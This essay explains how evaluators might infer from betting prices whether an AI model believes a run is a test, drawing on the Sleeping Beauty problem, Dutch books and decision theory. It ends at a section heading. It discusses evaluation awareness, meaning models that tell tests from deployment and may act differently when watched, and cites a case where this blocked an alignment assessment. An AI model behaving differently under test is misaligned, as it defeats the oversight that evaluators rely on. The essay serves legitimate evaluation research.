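# Inferring from bets whether an AI model believes it is being tested

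## The question and the Sleeping Beauty problem

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, test each model before they release it. Testers put the model in invented situations to see, for instance, whether it helps with a dangerous request or lies to finish a task. A *run* is one conversation or task that a model handles without any memory of its other runs. A *test* is a run meant to measure the model, while a run in *deployment* serves a real user or task.

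Recent models can often tell whether they are in a test or in real use. This ability is called *evaluation awareness*, a term that also covers a model's mere tendency to consider the question. An evaluator who suspects evaluation awareness may want to know the model's *credence* that the current run is a test, meaning its degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

An evaluator can estimate a model's credence that it is being tested by offering it a bet. The evaluator describes a ticket that pays 1 if the run is a test and 0 otherwise, and finds the most the model will pay for it, which is its *betting price*. A model with a credence of 0.7 can expect 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 from the ticket, so it should pay up to 0.7 and no more. A betting price of 0.7 would therefore reveal a credence of 0.7.

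Inferring an agent's belief from the price it puts on a bet can give the wrong answer, because the price may also depend on how the agent makes decisions and on the *payout rule*, which sets how often the bet settles, when, and in what currency. Philosophers and game theorists have debated this for decades in discussing the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about a woman who wakes and cannot tell whether she has woken before. A language model at the start of a run is in a similar position because it has no memory of its other runs.

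### Why evaluators want the number

A test is useful only if the model behaves in it roughly as it would elsewhere. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that a model that acts differently on test-like questions can invalidate any measurement of its behaviour. This is true whether training produced the habit by accident or the model follows a strategy, and a more capable judge of the answers would not help. Companies also have a commercial stake in this, because they use test scores to win customers, as The Information reported.

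Suppose a model passes up a hundred chances to sabotage a piece of software. If its credence that it was in a test was about 0.95 each time, the evaluator has learned how it acts when it believes it is being tested. The same results would be much better evidence of how it acts in deployment if its credence had been about 0.05.

In early 2026 this difficulty kept Apollo Research, an outside organisation, from giving a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo was to test the model for misalignment, meaning aims or conduct that the developer does not intend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that Apollo received one early version on January 24 and another on January 26. Preliminary testing found no egregious misalignment, but it found high levels of *verbalised* evaluation awareness, meaning that the model expressed the thought that it was being tested. Apollo judged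 that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop. It said its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Anthropic prints several passages in which the model considers whether it is in a test. One comes from a training exercise built around a long and increasingly emotional conversation. The model listed four possible explanations: a creative writing exercise, a social engineering test, a real person carried away by the exchange, or someone who had been testing its boundaries. A real user who tests a chatbot's boundaries is still deployment, so the word "test" in such text does not always refer to an evaluation. In another passage, the model found that a database it needed was practically empty and wondered whether it was in "a test scenario". When asked to prove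 a false theorem, it wondered whether the request was meant to see if it would notice the error.

None of these passages contains a probability. A model that lists four readings might write the same list whether it gives a test one chance in ten or nine in ten. Silence is also a poor guide to what a model believes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also examined Claude Opus 4.6, found that it mentioned evaluation less often than two earlier models but distinguished the institute's simulations from real use more accurately. A bet could provide a probability whether or not the model mentions testing, as long as the model bets as it believes.

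### Beliefs about one's own place

The claim "This run is a test" concerns the position of whoever makes it. It expresses a *self-locating belief*, which is a belief about where, when or which one of several similar subjects one is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) takes the standard example from the philosopher John Perry. A man in a supermarket follows a trail of sugar around the shelves, hoping to warn the shopper with the torn sack, and eventually realises that the sack is in his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stops and straightens the sack only when he comes to believe that *he* is making it.

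Another of Perry's characters, Rudolf Lingens, has amnesia and is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. However much he reads, he will not know who or where he is until he realizes that he is the person in the biography and that he is in the library described.

A language model could be in Lingens's position. Suppose two runs begin with exactly the same request, one from a tester and one from a customer. Even if the model knew every fact about both runs, it would not know which one it was in. In practice it is also unsure of plain facts, such as how many tests its developer carries out, so it is uncertain about both the world and its own place in it.

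Self-locating beliefs also cause trouble for the usual rule of learning. Under *conditionalization*, a person who learns a fact adopts, for every claim, the credence they previously had in that claim supposing that fact. Once they are certain of a claim, the rule keeps them certain of it forever. Yet a professor who is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon should give up that certainty by noon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general consensus that the rule needs amending or supplementing, and describes a number of rival proposals for doing so. There is therefore no settled rule for what a person should believe when they wake up unsure what day it is.

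### The story

Adam Elga brought the problem to philosophers' attention. The version here follows Elga (2000), *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, with the days filled in. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday, then toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on both Monday and Tuesday. After each waking they send her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget it, so that her beliefs return to what they were just before the experiment began. The wakings feel exactly alike, and Beauty knows all this in advance. When she wakes, what should her credence be that the coin landed heads?

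The puzzle is older than Elga's paper. Arnold Zuboff had devised cases of this kind in unpublished work, and Robert Stalnaker, who learned of them there, gave the problem its name. Game theorists had encountered it as a case of *imperfect recall*, in which a player cannot remember earlier moves or information. The puzzle does not require that such a drug exist. As Elga notes, Beauty only has to believe that the set-up is as described.

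When Beauty wakes, she knows that she is in one of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. Heads and Tuesday is ruled out because she would sleep through it. Her credence in heads therefore equals her credence in heads and Monday, and the dispute is about how to divide a total credence of 1 among the three situations. A *thirder* holds that heads should get 1/3, and a *halfer* holds that it should get 1/2.

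### Elga's argument for one third

A quick argument for 1/3 is to count wakings. If the researchers repeated the experiment a thousand times, about 500 wakings would follow heads and about 1,000 would follow tails, so roughly a third of all wakings would follow heads. Elga's main argument is instead based on what Beauty should think if she learned a little more. It doesn't rely on repetition or betting, and Elga contrasts it on the second point with an earlier analysis of a similar problem by the game theorists Aumann, Hart and Perry.

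Suppose that someone tells her the coin landed tails. She is now in tails-and-Monday or in tails-and-Tuesday. The two feel the same, and exactly the same facts about the world hold in both, so she has no ground for favouring either and should give them equal credence. But if they are equal once she knows that the coin landed tails, they must stand in the same proportion before she knows it:

P(tails, Monday) = P(tails, Tuesday).

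Now suppose that she learns instead that it is Monday. The researchers wake her on Monday whatever happens, so they could just as well leave the toss until Monday evening, and Elga holds that the timing of the toss should make no difference to her credence. If they do leave it, her credence in heads, once she knows the day, is a credence about a fair coin that nobody has yet tossed. That should be 1/2. So heads-and-Monday and tails-and-Monday are equally likely too:

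P(heads, Monday) = P(tails, Monday).

All three credences are therefore equal. They add up to 1, so each is 1/3.

As Elga saw, this has the strange result that Beauty has credence 1/2 in heads on Sunday but is certain that her credence will be 1/3 on Monday. In between, she learns nothing that rules out any way the world might be, and her reasoning is not impaired, since she gets the drug only after the first waking. Elga accepts the shift because Beauty's own place in time has become relevant to whether the coin lands heads. She does not know whether it is Monday, when heads and tails are equally likely, or Tuesday, when heads is impossible.

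### Lewis's argument for one half

David Lewis's 2001 reply began by rejecting that oddity. Before the experiment, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 because the coin is fair, and only new evidence about the coin should change it. She knew all along that she would wake, so waking gives her no such evidence, and her credence in heads stays at 1/2.

Lewis agrees with Elga that the two tails cases are equally likely, so they split the remaining half and get 1/4 each. He rejects Elga's claim about Monday. If Beauty learns that it is Monday, she rules out tails-and-Tuesday, which leaves 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for tails. Her credence in heads then rises to 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

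| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Heads, after learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder (Elga) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Halfer (Lewis) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |

The last column shows an awkward consequence of Lewis's view. The coin can be tossed as late as Monday evening, so a halfer who knows it is Monday must think a fair coin that has not yet been tossed is twice as likely to land heads as tails. Lewis's defence was that learning it is Monday gives Beauty evidence about the future, namely that she is not now in it. Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, finds this hard to reconcile with the rest of Lewis's argument. If learning "it is Monday" can bear on the coin, then learning "I am now in the experiment, and it is no longer Sunday" might too, and Lewis gives no reason for counting only the first as evidence.

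Bostrom also argues against the thirder view. In his variant of the story, tails leads to a million more wakings after Monday's. Elga's reasoning still applies, so Beauty must give heads a credence of 1 in 1,000,002. She would be nearly certain that a fair coin that had not yet been tossed would land tails. Bostrom also describes a philosopher who tells physicists not to bother with an experiment to decide between two theories of the cosmos. One theory implies a trillion times as many observers as the other, and the philosopher, reasoning much as a thirder does about wakings, concludes that it is about a trillion times more likely. Bostrom's own "hybrid" view combines parts of the halfer and thirder positions: Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 when she wakes and remains 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday. This appears to violate conditionalization, but Bostrom argues that it does not.

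In *Sleeping Beauty's Evidence*, Russell (2020) challenges the halfer's main premise, that Beauty learns nothing relevant. He starts with someone who wakes up disoriented and knows only that it is Monday or Tuesday and that a fair coin has been flipped. There are four possible combinations of day and coin result, each with probability 1/4. This person then reads a card saying that if the coin landed heads, there is no waking on Tuesday. Since they are awake, they can rule out heads-and-Tuesday, and the probability of each remaining case rises to 1/3. Beauty has all of this evidence too, although she acquired it in a different order.

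On Russell's account, Beauty learns that she is awake *today*. A bystander who stays awake on both days, and who has also lost track of the date, gets some evidence for tails from seeing Beauty wake, since on heads she might have slept through the day. Beauty observes the same fact. The bystander could also have seen her sleeping and so gained evidence for heads, whereas Beauty can never notice that she is asleep, so her evidence can only favor tails. Russell defends such one-sided evidence with an everyday parallel. Someone anxious about being unpopular asks a friend who knows the truth to wake him in the night only if he is popular. If he finds himself awake, he has good news, even though he could never have found himself asleep.

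Russell does not claim to have settled the question, because Beauty might have further evidence that cancels the effect. But the bystander makes it hard to maintain that Beauty learns nothing from waking, and halfers now have to explain what that further evidence would be. The million wakings remain a real problem for thirders. Even with a fair coin, a public schedule and a perfectly rational Beauty, there is still no agreed credence against which an evaluator could check what she says or does.

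### Two rules for choosing

What Beauty should do is a separate question from what she should believe, and the answer can depend on a dispute in *decision theory*, the study of rational choice. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent should choose the act that would cause the best expected result. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent should choose the act that gives the best expected result when the act itself is treated as evidence, including evidence about what the agent does on other occasions. The two theories usually lead to the same choice. For example, both favor studying for an exam, because studying helps to cause a pass and is also a good sign of one.

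They lead to different choices in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. Two players sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or refuse. They are psychological twins who think alike and know it. Suppose the twins make the same choice nine times in ten. Suppose also that each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both refuse. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 4.

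An evidential decision theorist treats her own choice as evidence of her twin's, so if she cooperates, her twin probably has too. She cooperates because her expected payoff is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 if she does and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 if she refuses.

A causal decision theorist replies that her choice cannot affect her twin's. If her twin cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating brings her 3*p* on average, and refusing brings her 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1. Refusing brings her one more whatever *p* is, so she refuses. The encyclopedia calls cooperating here "auspicious but not efficacious," meaning that it is a good sign but does not help bring about the good outcome.

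Beauty on Monday and Beauty on Tuesday are very nearly such twins. She has the same evidence and reasons the same way on both days, so she will almost certainly make the same decision at each waking. Yet Monday's decision does not cause Tuesday's, because the drug erases her memory of it. Two runs of one language model that open with the same words are related in much the same way. A causal decision theorist in Beauty's place considers only the effects of her choice at this waking. An evidential decision theorist also treats that choice as evidence about the other waking, which she either cannot remember or has not yet reached.

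## The view that a fair betting price reveals the belief

Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently proposed, within about two years of each other, that a bet can measure a belief. Ramsey wrote his essay in 1926, but it was published only in 1931, after his death. He had considered measuring how strongly a belief is felt, but rejected the idea because people feel almost nothing about what they take for granted. Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, gives the example of a person cutting a slice of bread, who is sure that it will nourish and not poison them but feels nothing about it. Ramsey instead took the strength of a belief to be how far a person would act on it, and betting is an action with a number attached. He also thought betting was less artificial than it looks, since anyone who walks to the station is in a sense betting that a train will run.

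De Finetti used the method in his classes. He had students name prices on Italian football matches and invited the porter to join in. The porter nearly always did best, because he knew the most about football.

### Why the price should match the credence

If an agent's credence in a claim is 0.7, she expects to gain by buying a ticket on it for less than 0.7 or selling one for more. At exactly 0.7, she has no reason to prefer either side. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, define a fair bet as one that the agent is willing both to buy and to sell.

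A person who knows that she will be the buyer has a reason to name a low price and haggle. In Gillies's procedure, she therefore names her price before a psychologist decides whether she buys or sells. If she gives a probability of 0.7 to an event, and the bet pays 1 if it happens, she expects to lose 0.1 if she names 0.8 and has to buy, or if she names 0.6 and has to sell. If she names 0.7, she expects no loss in either role.

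De Finetti later came to doubt this arrangement, as Berkovitz recounts in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*. A bettor who faces a bookmaker is playing a game, and she may do better by basing her price on her guess of the bookmaker's credence than on her own. Suppose her credence is 0.7 and she believes the psychologist's is 0.4. If she names 0.45, she can expect the psychologist to sell her the ticket at that price, and she would be paying 0.45 for something she values at 0.7.

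The price also matches the credence only if each further unit of money is worth as much to the bettor as the last. Someone with total savings of 1 and a credence of 0.7, who values every doubling of her wealth equally, would pay only about 0.57 for the ticket. Small stakes reduce this problem, but Ramsey feared that people would not care about such small sums. Gillies thinks a tester can usually find a stake large enough to make the person think but too small to hurt her.

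The bettor must also know at least as much as the bookmaker. If the bookmaker has already seen how a coin landed, his eagerness to sell her a ticket on heads is a reason to doubt heads, and she may lose even if her credence was sensible. Buying the bet must not change whether the claim is true. The blog post *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* gives the example of a bet that one will buy no bets today. A person might be nearly certain of this and still be foolish to pay much for the ticket, because buying it makes the claim false. Finally, someone must be able to settle the bet. De Finetti restricted probability to claims that people can check, and a bet on any other claim would never pay out.

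### Two ways to pay for an honest report

De Finetti's remedy for the trouble with the bookmaker was to do without one. He turned to a version of the Brier score, which is a *proper scoring rule*: the agent reports a probability, and gets the best expected score by reporting her true credence. Under the Brier score, an agent who reports *r* loses (1 − *r*)² if the claim is true and *r*² if it is false. If her credence is *p*, her expected loss is

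*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Her report does not affect the last term, and the squared difference is zero only when *r* = *p*. If her credence is 0.7, she expects to lose 0.21 if she reports 0.7, and 0.25 if she reports either 0.5 or 0.9.

Without the squares, she would lose 1 − *r* if the claim were true and *r* if it were false, so her expected loss would be 0.7 − 0.4*r*. She would then do best to report 1, even though she is not certain the claim is true.

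Another scheme uses a randomly drawn probability to decide which bet the agent gets. The agent reports *r*, and a machine then draws a number *x* uniformly between 0 and 1. If *x* is no higher than *r*, she gets a ticket that wins a fixed prize if the claim is true. If *x* is higher, she gets a lottery that wins the same prize with probability *x*. In reporting *r*, she is therefore choosing the value of *x* above which she would rather have the lottery.

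If the agent with a credence of 0.7 reports 0.9 and the machine draws 0.8, she keeps a ticket that she thinks has a 0.7 chance of winning, when she could have had a lottery with a 0.8 chance. If she reports 0.5 and the machine draws 0.6, she gets a lottery with a 0.6 chance and gives up a ticket she thinks is better. Before the draw, her overall chance of the prize is 0.745 if she reports 0.7, and 0.725 if she reports either 0.5 or 0.9.

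The Brier score gives an agent an incentive to report its true belief only if it values each extra dollar equally. Drawing a probability at random avoids this condition because there is only one prize, so the agent only has to prefer a larger chance of winning it to a smaller one. The prize must still be worth as much to the agent if the claim is true as if it is false.

Both schemes reward sincerity, but a sincere report can still be badly wrong. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, asked five language models how likely their answers to newly generated reasoning questions were to be correct. The models overestimated this probability by between 20% (GPT o1) and 60% (GPT 3.5). People answered 66% of such questions correctly and put their accuracy at 70%. A scoring rule gives an overconfident agent no reason to report less confidence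 than she has. This is not a defect for an evaluator who wants to know what a model believes about being tested, since a mistaken belief can affect the model's behaviour as much as a correct one.

### Hitchcock's Dutch book

If a fair price reveals a credence, then a fault in someone's prices may reveal a fault in her credences. The usual sign of such a fault is a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that the agent would accept individually but that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone would pay 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. She would spend 1.2 on the pair and collect 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that a bookmaker can construct such a set against anyone whose prices break the laws of probability. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that no one can do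 this to an agent whose prices obey those laws, given suitable limits on the bets allowed.

A halfer's credences obey the laws of probability at any one moment, so Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, spreads the bets over time. On Sunday, the bookmaker offers Beauty an even bet of 15 on tails. At each waking, he offers her an even bet of 10 on heads. A halfer's credence in heads is 1/2 both on Sunday and at each waking, so every bet looks fair to her, and a tiny bonus on each would make them all attractive.

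| | Sunday: 15 on tails | Monday: 10 on heads | Tuesday: 10 on heads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −15 | +10 | asleep, no bet | −5 |
| Tails | +15 | −10 | −10 | −5 |

The bookmaker needs no inside knowledge. Milano points out in *Bayesian Beauty* that the bookmaker could go through the same wakings as Beauty, and so know no more than she does each time he offers the bet.

The waking bets bring the halfer 10 on heads and cost her 20 on tails, which is a loss on average. The Sunday bet of 15 moves money from one outcome to the other until both show the same loss. A bookmaker can do this whenever the waking bets lose on average over the whole experiment. Suppose Beauty buys a ticket on heads at price *q* each time she wakes. She gains 1 − *q* once if the coin lands heads and loses *q* twice if it lands tails, so her average result is

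½(1 − *q*) − ½(2*q*) = ½(1 − 3*q*).

This is zero only when *q* is 1/3. The bookmaker sells her tickets if her fair price is higher and buys them from her if it is lower, and in both cases a suitable bet on Sunday completes the Dutch book. A thirder, whose fair price is 1/3, turns down the even bet on heads when she wakes because she expects to lose 3.33 on it.

Hitchcock concludes that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3. This follows if her fair betting price equals her credence, because 1/3 is the only fair price that protects her from a guaranteed loss.

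The argument against the halfer blames her credence for the loss, rather than her way of choosing. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* tries to justify this step for Dutch books in general. It considers a second agent with the same credences who cares only about the money from the bet in front of her and always takes the option with the best expected result. If she accepts a sure loss, the fault cannot lie in her aims or in how she chooses, so it must lie in her credences, and anyone who shares them shares the fault. The post expresses some reservations about the premise that an agent who considers bets one at a time is irrational if they add up to a loss. This premise is especially doubtful in Beauty's case, because the coin determines how many bets she makes. Bradley and Leitgeb reject Hitchcock's argument on similar grounds, and Draper and Pust also doubt it.

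Abramowitz (2025) objects instead, in *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder*, that a sensible Beauty would not accept every bet with a positive expected return. For example, a bet on a fair coin that adds 50% to the stake on heads and takes away 40% on tails returns 1.05 times the stake on average, but a person who keeps betting all her money has only 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of it left after one head and one tail. Abramowitz's Beauty accepts a bet only if it would make her wealth grow over many repetitions.

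The thirder is still safe under this stricter rule, and the halfer is not. Let *H* and *T* be the factors by which the Sunday bet multiplies Beauty's wealth on heads and on tails, and *h* and *t* the factors for the bet at each waking. She accepts the Sunday bet only if *H* × *T* is above 1. A thirder gives tails twice the weight of heads when she wakes, so she accepts the waking bet only if *h* × *t*² is above 1. Multiplying the two conditions gives

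(*H* × *h*) × (*T* × *t*²) > 1.

The first bracket is her final wealth on heads and the second is that on tails, each as a multiple of her starting wealth. They cannot both be below 1, so no Dutch book is possible. A halfer requires only that *h* × *t* be above 1, and Abramowitz constructs a Dutch book against her. The Sunday bet doubles her wealth on tails and loses her slightly over a third of it on heads. The waking bet increases her wealth by half on heads and loses her slightly under a third of it each time on tails. She ends up with slightly less than she started with on heads, and with about 2 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/9 of her starting wealth on tails. Hitchcock's result therefore does not depend on assuming that Beauty values every extra dollar equally.

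### Milano's defence of one third

A safe betting price would be poor support for a credence of 1/3 if Beauty could reach that credence only by breaking the ordinary rules of learning. Elga thought that her shift from 1/2 to 1/3 did not come from new information. Milano, like Russell, argues that she does learn something, and shows that conditionalizing on it gives her a credence of 1/3.

Milano's model has the same four combinations of coin result and day as Russell's, including the one in which Beauty sleeps through Tuesday. Let *α* be the prior probability that today is Monday if the coin landed heads. Beauty is awake today if the coin landed tails, or if it landed heads and today is Monday, so

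P(awake today) = ½ + ½*α* = (1 + *α*)/2, and

P(heads, given awake today) = *α*/(1 + *α*).

Milano sets *α* at 1/2, since Beauty has no reason to favour either day before she takes her waking into account. The probability that she is awake *today* is then 3/4, although she was certain to wake on Monday. Her credence in heads after waking is 1/3.

Milano considers the objection that Beauty could never find herself asleep, and replies that people assign probability to states they could never observe. For example, a traveller who buys insurance assigns some probability to dying in a crash, though she could never learn that it had happened.

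Setting *α* = 1 in the same formula gives Lewis's answer. Waking is then certain, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. But if Beauty also divides the probability of tails equally between the two days, as Lewis does, she must be certain of being awake if today is Tuesday, even though the rules of the experiment give her only a 1/2 chance of waking on Tuesday. This is a serious difficulty for Lewis, although Milano's own choice of *α* rests on the controversial principle that one should divide credence equally among cases one has no reason to tell apart.

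In this model halfers and thirders both obey conditionalization and differ only in their starting probabilities. Hitchcock's Dutch book is therefore puzzling, because Lewis had argued that an agent needs to plan to conditionalize to avoid Dutch books over time, and the halfer does so but still loses. Milano's explanation is that Lewis considered bets at two times, before and after the agent learns something, while Hitchcock's book needs an extra bet on Tuesday, which Beauty makes only if the coin landed tails. Milano therefore does not regard the book as proof that halfers are incoherent, and suggests that Dutch books of varying length may bring in strategic considerations that affect Beauty's odds. The case for 1/3 in *Bayesian Beauty* rests on what Beauty learns and does not depend on her being offered bets.

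### Reading a model's price

On this view, an evaluator can measure a model's credence by attaching a bet to every run, in both testing and deployment, and settling each bet separately, as Hitchcock's bookmaker does at each waking. Either of the two payment schemes can replace the bookmaker. If the model bets by expected value, which experiments would have to test, the evaluator can read its credence directly from its betting price.

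Suppose the same opening request occurs in 200 tests and 800 deployment runs, and the model knows these figures but cannot tell the runs apart. Its credence that the present run is a test should be 0.2. Suppose also that in every run it buys, at price *q*, a ticket that pays 1 if the run is a test. It pays 1,000*q* in total and collects 200, so it breaks even when *q* is 0.2. The evaluator does not need to correct the price for the number of runs, because the credence already accounts for it.

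The thirder's reasoning matters when the number of runs is uncertain. Suppose a developer tosses a fair coin and uses the request once in deployment if it lands heads, or in two separate tests if it lands tails. A model that reasons as a thirder has a credence of 2/3 that it is in a test. If it bets in every run at price *q*, it loses *q* once on heads and gains 1 − *q* twice on tails, so its break-even price is also 2/3. An evaluator who accepts Hitchcock's argument would read a price of 2/3 as a credence of 2/3. If the model's fair price were 1/2, the same evaluator would conclude that the model had a mistaken credence of 1/2.

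## The view that payouts push price and belief apart

In *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, Bradley and Leitgeb accept Hitchcock's safe price of 1/3 for a ticket on heads but deny that Beauty's credence must equal it. They describe two cases in which an agent should bet at odds that differ from its credence, and argue that Beauty is in the same position.

### Forgery and Hallucination

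In *Forgery*, a bookmaker offers an agent a ticket that pays 1 if a fair coin landed heads. If the coin landed tails, the money is real. If it landed heads, someone has swapped all the notes, hers and the bookmaker's, for forgeries that neither of them can detect. The agent knows these rules. The offer looks the same to her however the coin landed, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2.

Yet she should pay nothing for the ticket. On tails she loses her price *q* in real money, and on heads she pays with worthless notes and collects worthless notes. Her expected result is

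½ × 0 + ½ × (−*q*) = −½*q*,

which is a loss at any price above zero. The forgeries matter because they keep her from learning the result. If the bookmaker simply made no offer on heads, an offer would tell her that the coin had landed tails, and her credence in heads would fall along with her price.

Rees, in *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, mentions a real bet whose winnings would be worthless if the claim were true. The bookmaker William Hill reportedly took £119 in bets, at a million to one, that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would end the world. Even a customer who thought the danger was serious had no reason to bet, because nobody could have collected the winnings. A bet on "this run is a test" has the same flaw if a model has no use for money it wins in a test.

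*Hallucination* has two stages. If the coin landed tails, the agent gets a real offer of a ticket on heads at each stage. If it landed heads, she gets one real offer and hallucinates the other, in an order she does not know. Buying a hallucinated ticket leaves her wallet untouched. When an offer seems to come, there are four possibilities: the first or second offer on tails, the real offer on heads, and the imaginary one on heads. Bradley and Leitgeb give each a probability of 1/4, so her credence in heads is 1/2. If she buys at price *q*, she expects

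¼(1 − *q*) + ¼ × 0 − ¼*q* − ¼*q* = ¼(1 − 3*q*).

This is zero when *q* is 1/3. Her fair price is therefore 1/3, although her credence is 1/2.

Halfers and thirders have no reason to disagree about that credence, because the agent experiences two offers whichever way the coin lands. Her decision rule makes no difference either. If she treats buying now as a sign that she buys at both stages, her expected gain is ½(1 − *q*) − ½ × 2*q*, which is also zero when *q* = 1/3. So even an agent who reasons perfectly can have a price that differs from her belief.

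In both cases, the size or existence of the bet depends on the outcome, and the agent cannot tell which bet she has. Bradley and Leitgeb therefore add a condition to the usual list: a price reflects a belief only if the bet's size or existence is not secretly correlated with its outcome.

*Beauty, Odds, and Credence* (Yamada) points out that a gap between price and belief can also arise without secrecy. Suppose the government refunds half the price of every losing ticket. If a ticket on a fair coin pays 1 and costs *q*, a losing bettor is out only ½*q*, so the fair price solves ½(1 − *q*) = ½ × ½*q*, and *q* is 2/3. The bettor knows about the refund and still thinks heads and tails are equally likely. Her fair price depends on everything she stands to gain or lose in each outcome, which may differ from what is printed on the ticket. The real terms need to be secret only when seeing them would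 reveal the result.

### Whether Beauty is in the same position

To turn Hallucination into Sleeping Beauty, Bradley and Leitgeb replace the hallucination with sleep and add a drug so that Beauty cannot tell a second offer from a first. In their view, the Monday bet on heads is fair at even odds, but the Tuesday bet is offered only if she will lose it. She doesn't know which bet she faces, so she should turn down even odds while keeping a credence of 1/2. They challenge Hitchcock either to show that the credence in Hallucination should be 1/3 or to name some information that Beauty has and the hallucinating agent lacks.

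Thirders can meet the second demand. Russell and Milano hold that Beauty learns that she is awake today. The hallucinating agent experiences an offer at both stages whatever happens, so she can't rule out any of her four possibilities. Beauty would be asleep in the possibility that corresponds to the imaginary offer, so she can rule it out when she is awake. Replacing the hallucination with sleep is therefore a larger change than Bradley and Leitgeb allow.

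The analogy also fails with a halfer's own probabilities. A halfer gives 1/2 to heads-and-Monday and 1/4 to each of the tails cases. If she considers only the bet in front of her, an even bet of 1 on heads has an expected value of 1/2 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. In Hallucination the same bet has an expected value of −1/4, because half the probability of heads goes to an imaginary offer that pays nothing, whereas all of Beauty's offers are real.

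Bovens and Rabinowicz (2010), in *The Puzzle of the Hats*, distinguish the cases by the probability that an apparent offer is real. In Forgery this probability is 0 on heads and 1 on tails, while in Hallucination it is 1/2 on heads and 1 on tails. In Sleeping Beauty it is 1 on both, since Beauty can take any bet she seems to be offered. Only the number of real offers varies, with one on heads and two on tails.

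A difference in the chance that the bet is real should change anyone's price, but a difference in the number of offers matters only to an agent who treats her present choice as a sign of what she chooses at other times. Bovens and Rabinowicz seem right to conclude that Bradley and Leitgeb have either confused these two kinds of dependence or assumed evidential decision theory. The condition drawn from Forgery and Hallucination is sound, but it does not by itself show that a halfer should bet at 1/3.

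### Draper and Pust's Dutch book

Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Sleeping Beauty*, also find the criticism of Hitchcock unconvincing, but they worry that his Dutch book does not work against a halfer who follows evidential decision theory. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, explains that such a halfer turns down Hitchcock's waking bets. Draper and Pust designed another Dutch book that does not depend on which decision theory Beauty follows.

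Their bookmaker makes the second bet only after Beauty has learned that it is Monday. At that point Lewis's halfer has a credence of 2/3 in heads, so she thinks it fair to stake 20 on heads to win 10. Suppose that on Sunday she also bet 15 on tails at even odds. She then loses 5 overall whether the coin lands heads (she loses 15 and wins 10) or tails (she wins 15 and loses 20).

She makes exactly one bet on Monday whether the coin lands heads or tails, and there is no other waking bet that her choice could be evidence about. Her betting price therefore matches her credence, so both causal and evidential agents lose if they share Lewis's view. Yamada shows that a bookmaker can make anyone lose this way if her odds on the coin are not even once she knows it is Monday.

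The argument works against Lewis but does not show that Beauty's credence on waking should be 1/3. A *double halfer*, who holds Bostrom's hybrid view, still has a credence of 1/2 once she knows that it is Monday. She then accepts only even odds, so the argument does not work against her. Yamada counts this in favour of the double halfer, who must still explain why learning the day leaves her credence unchanged. Both kinds of halfer have the same credence when they wake, so the calculations below apply to both.

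### How the decision rule changes the price

In 2002, before Hitchcock published his Dutch book, Frank Arntzenius had already noticed that a halfer's response to bets of this kind depends on her decision theory. A 2008 blog post, *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, gives a worked example. At each waking a halfer can pay 40 for a ticket that pays 100 on heads. She gains 60 if the coin landed heads and loses 40 for each ticket she buys if it landed tails. Her expected result for the whole experiment depends on what she does now and on what she would do at the other waking, if there is one:

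| | Buys at the other waking | Does not buy at the other waking |
|---|---|---|
| Buys now | −10 | +10 |
| Does not buy now | −20 | 0 |

The top left figure, for instance, is ½ × 60 − ½ × 80 = −10. A causal decision theorist buys because buying now leaves her 10 better off in either column. An evidential decision theorist expects to make the same choice at both wakings, so she compares −10 for buying twice on tails with 0 for never buying, and refuses. The twins' Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure.

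The post defends the causal halfer, even though a further bet can turn her average loss into a certain one. It argues that she controls only what she does now, and that refusing now would make things worse whatever happens at the other waking. A commenter objected that no rational person would take a bet on which she will really lose money. That disagreement also affects how much a Dutch book can prove. Yamada argues that a causal thirder, who escapes Hitchcock's Dutch book, cannot cite that escape as a reason for her view. The sure loss comes from adding up bets on different days, and her theory tells her to ignore losses that her present choice does not cause.

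### Four agents and two payout rules

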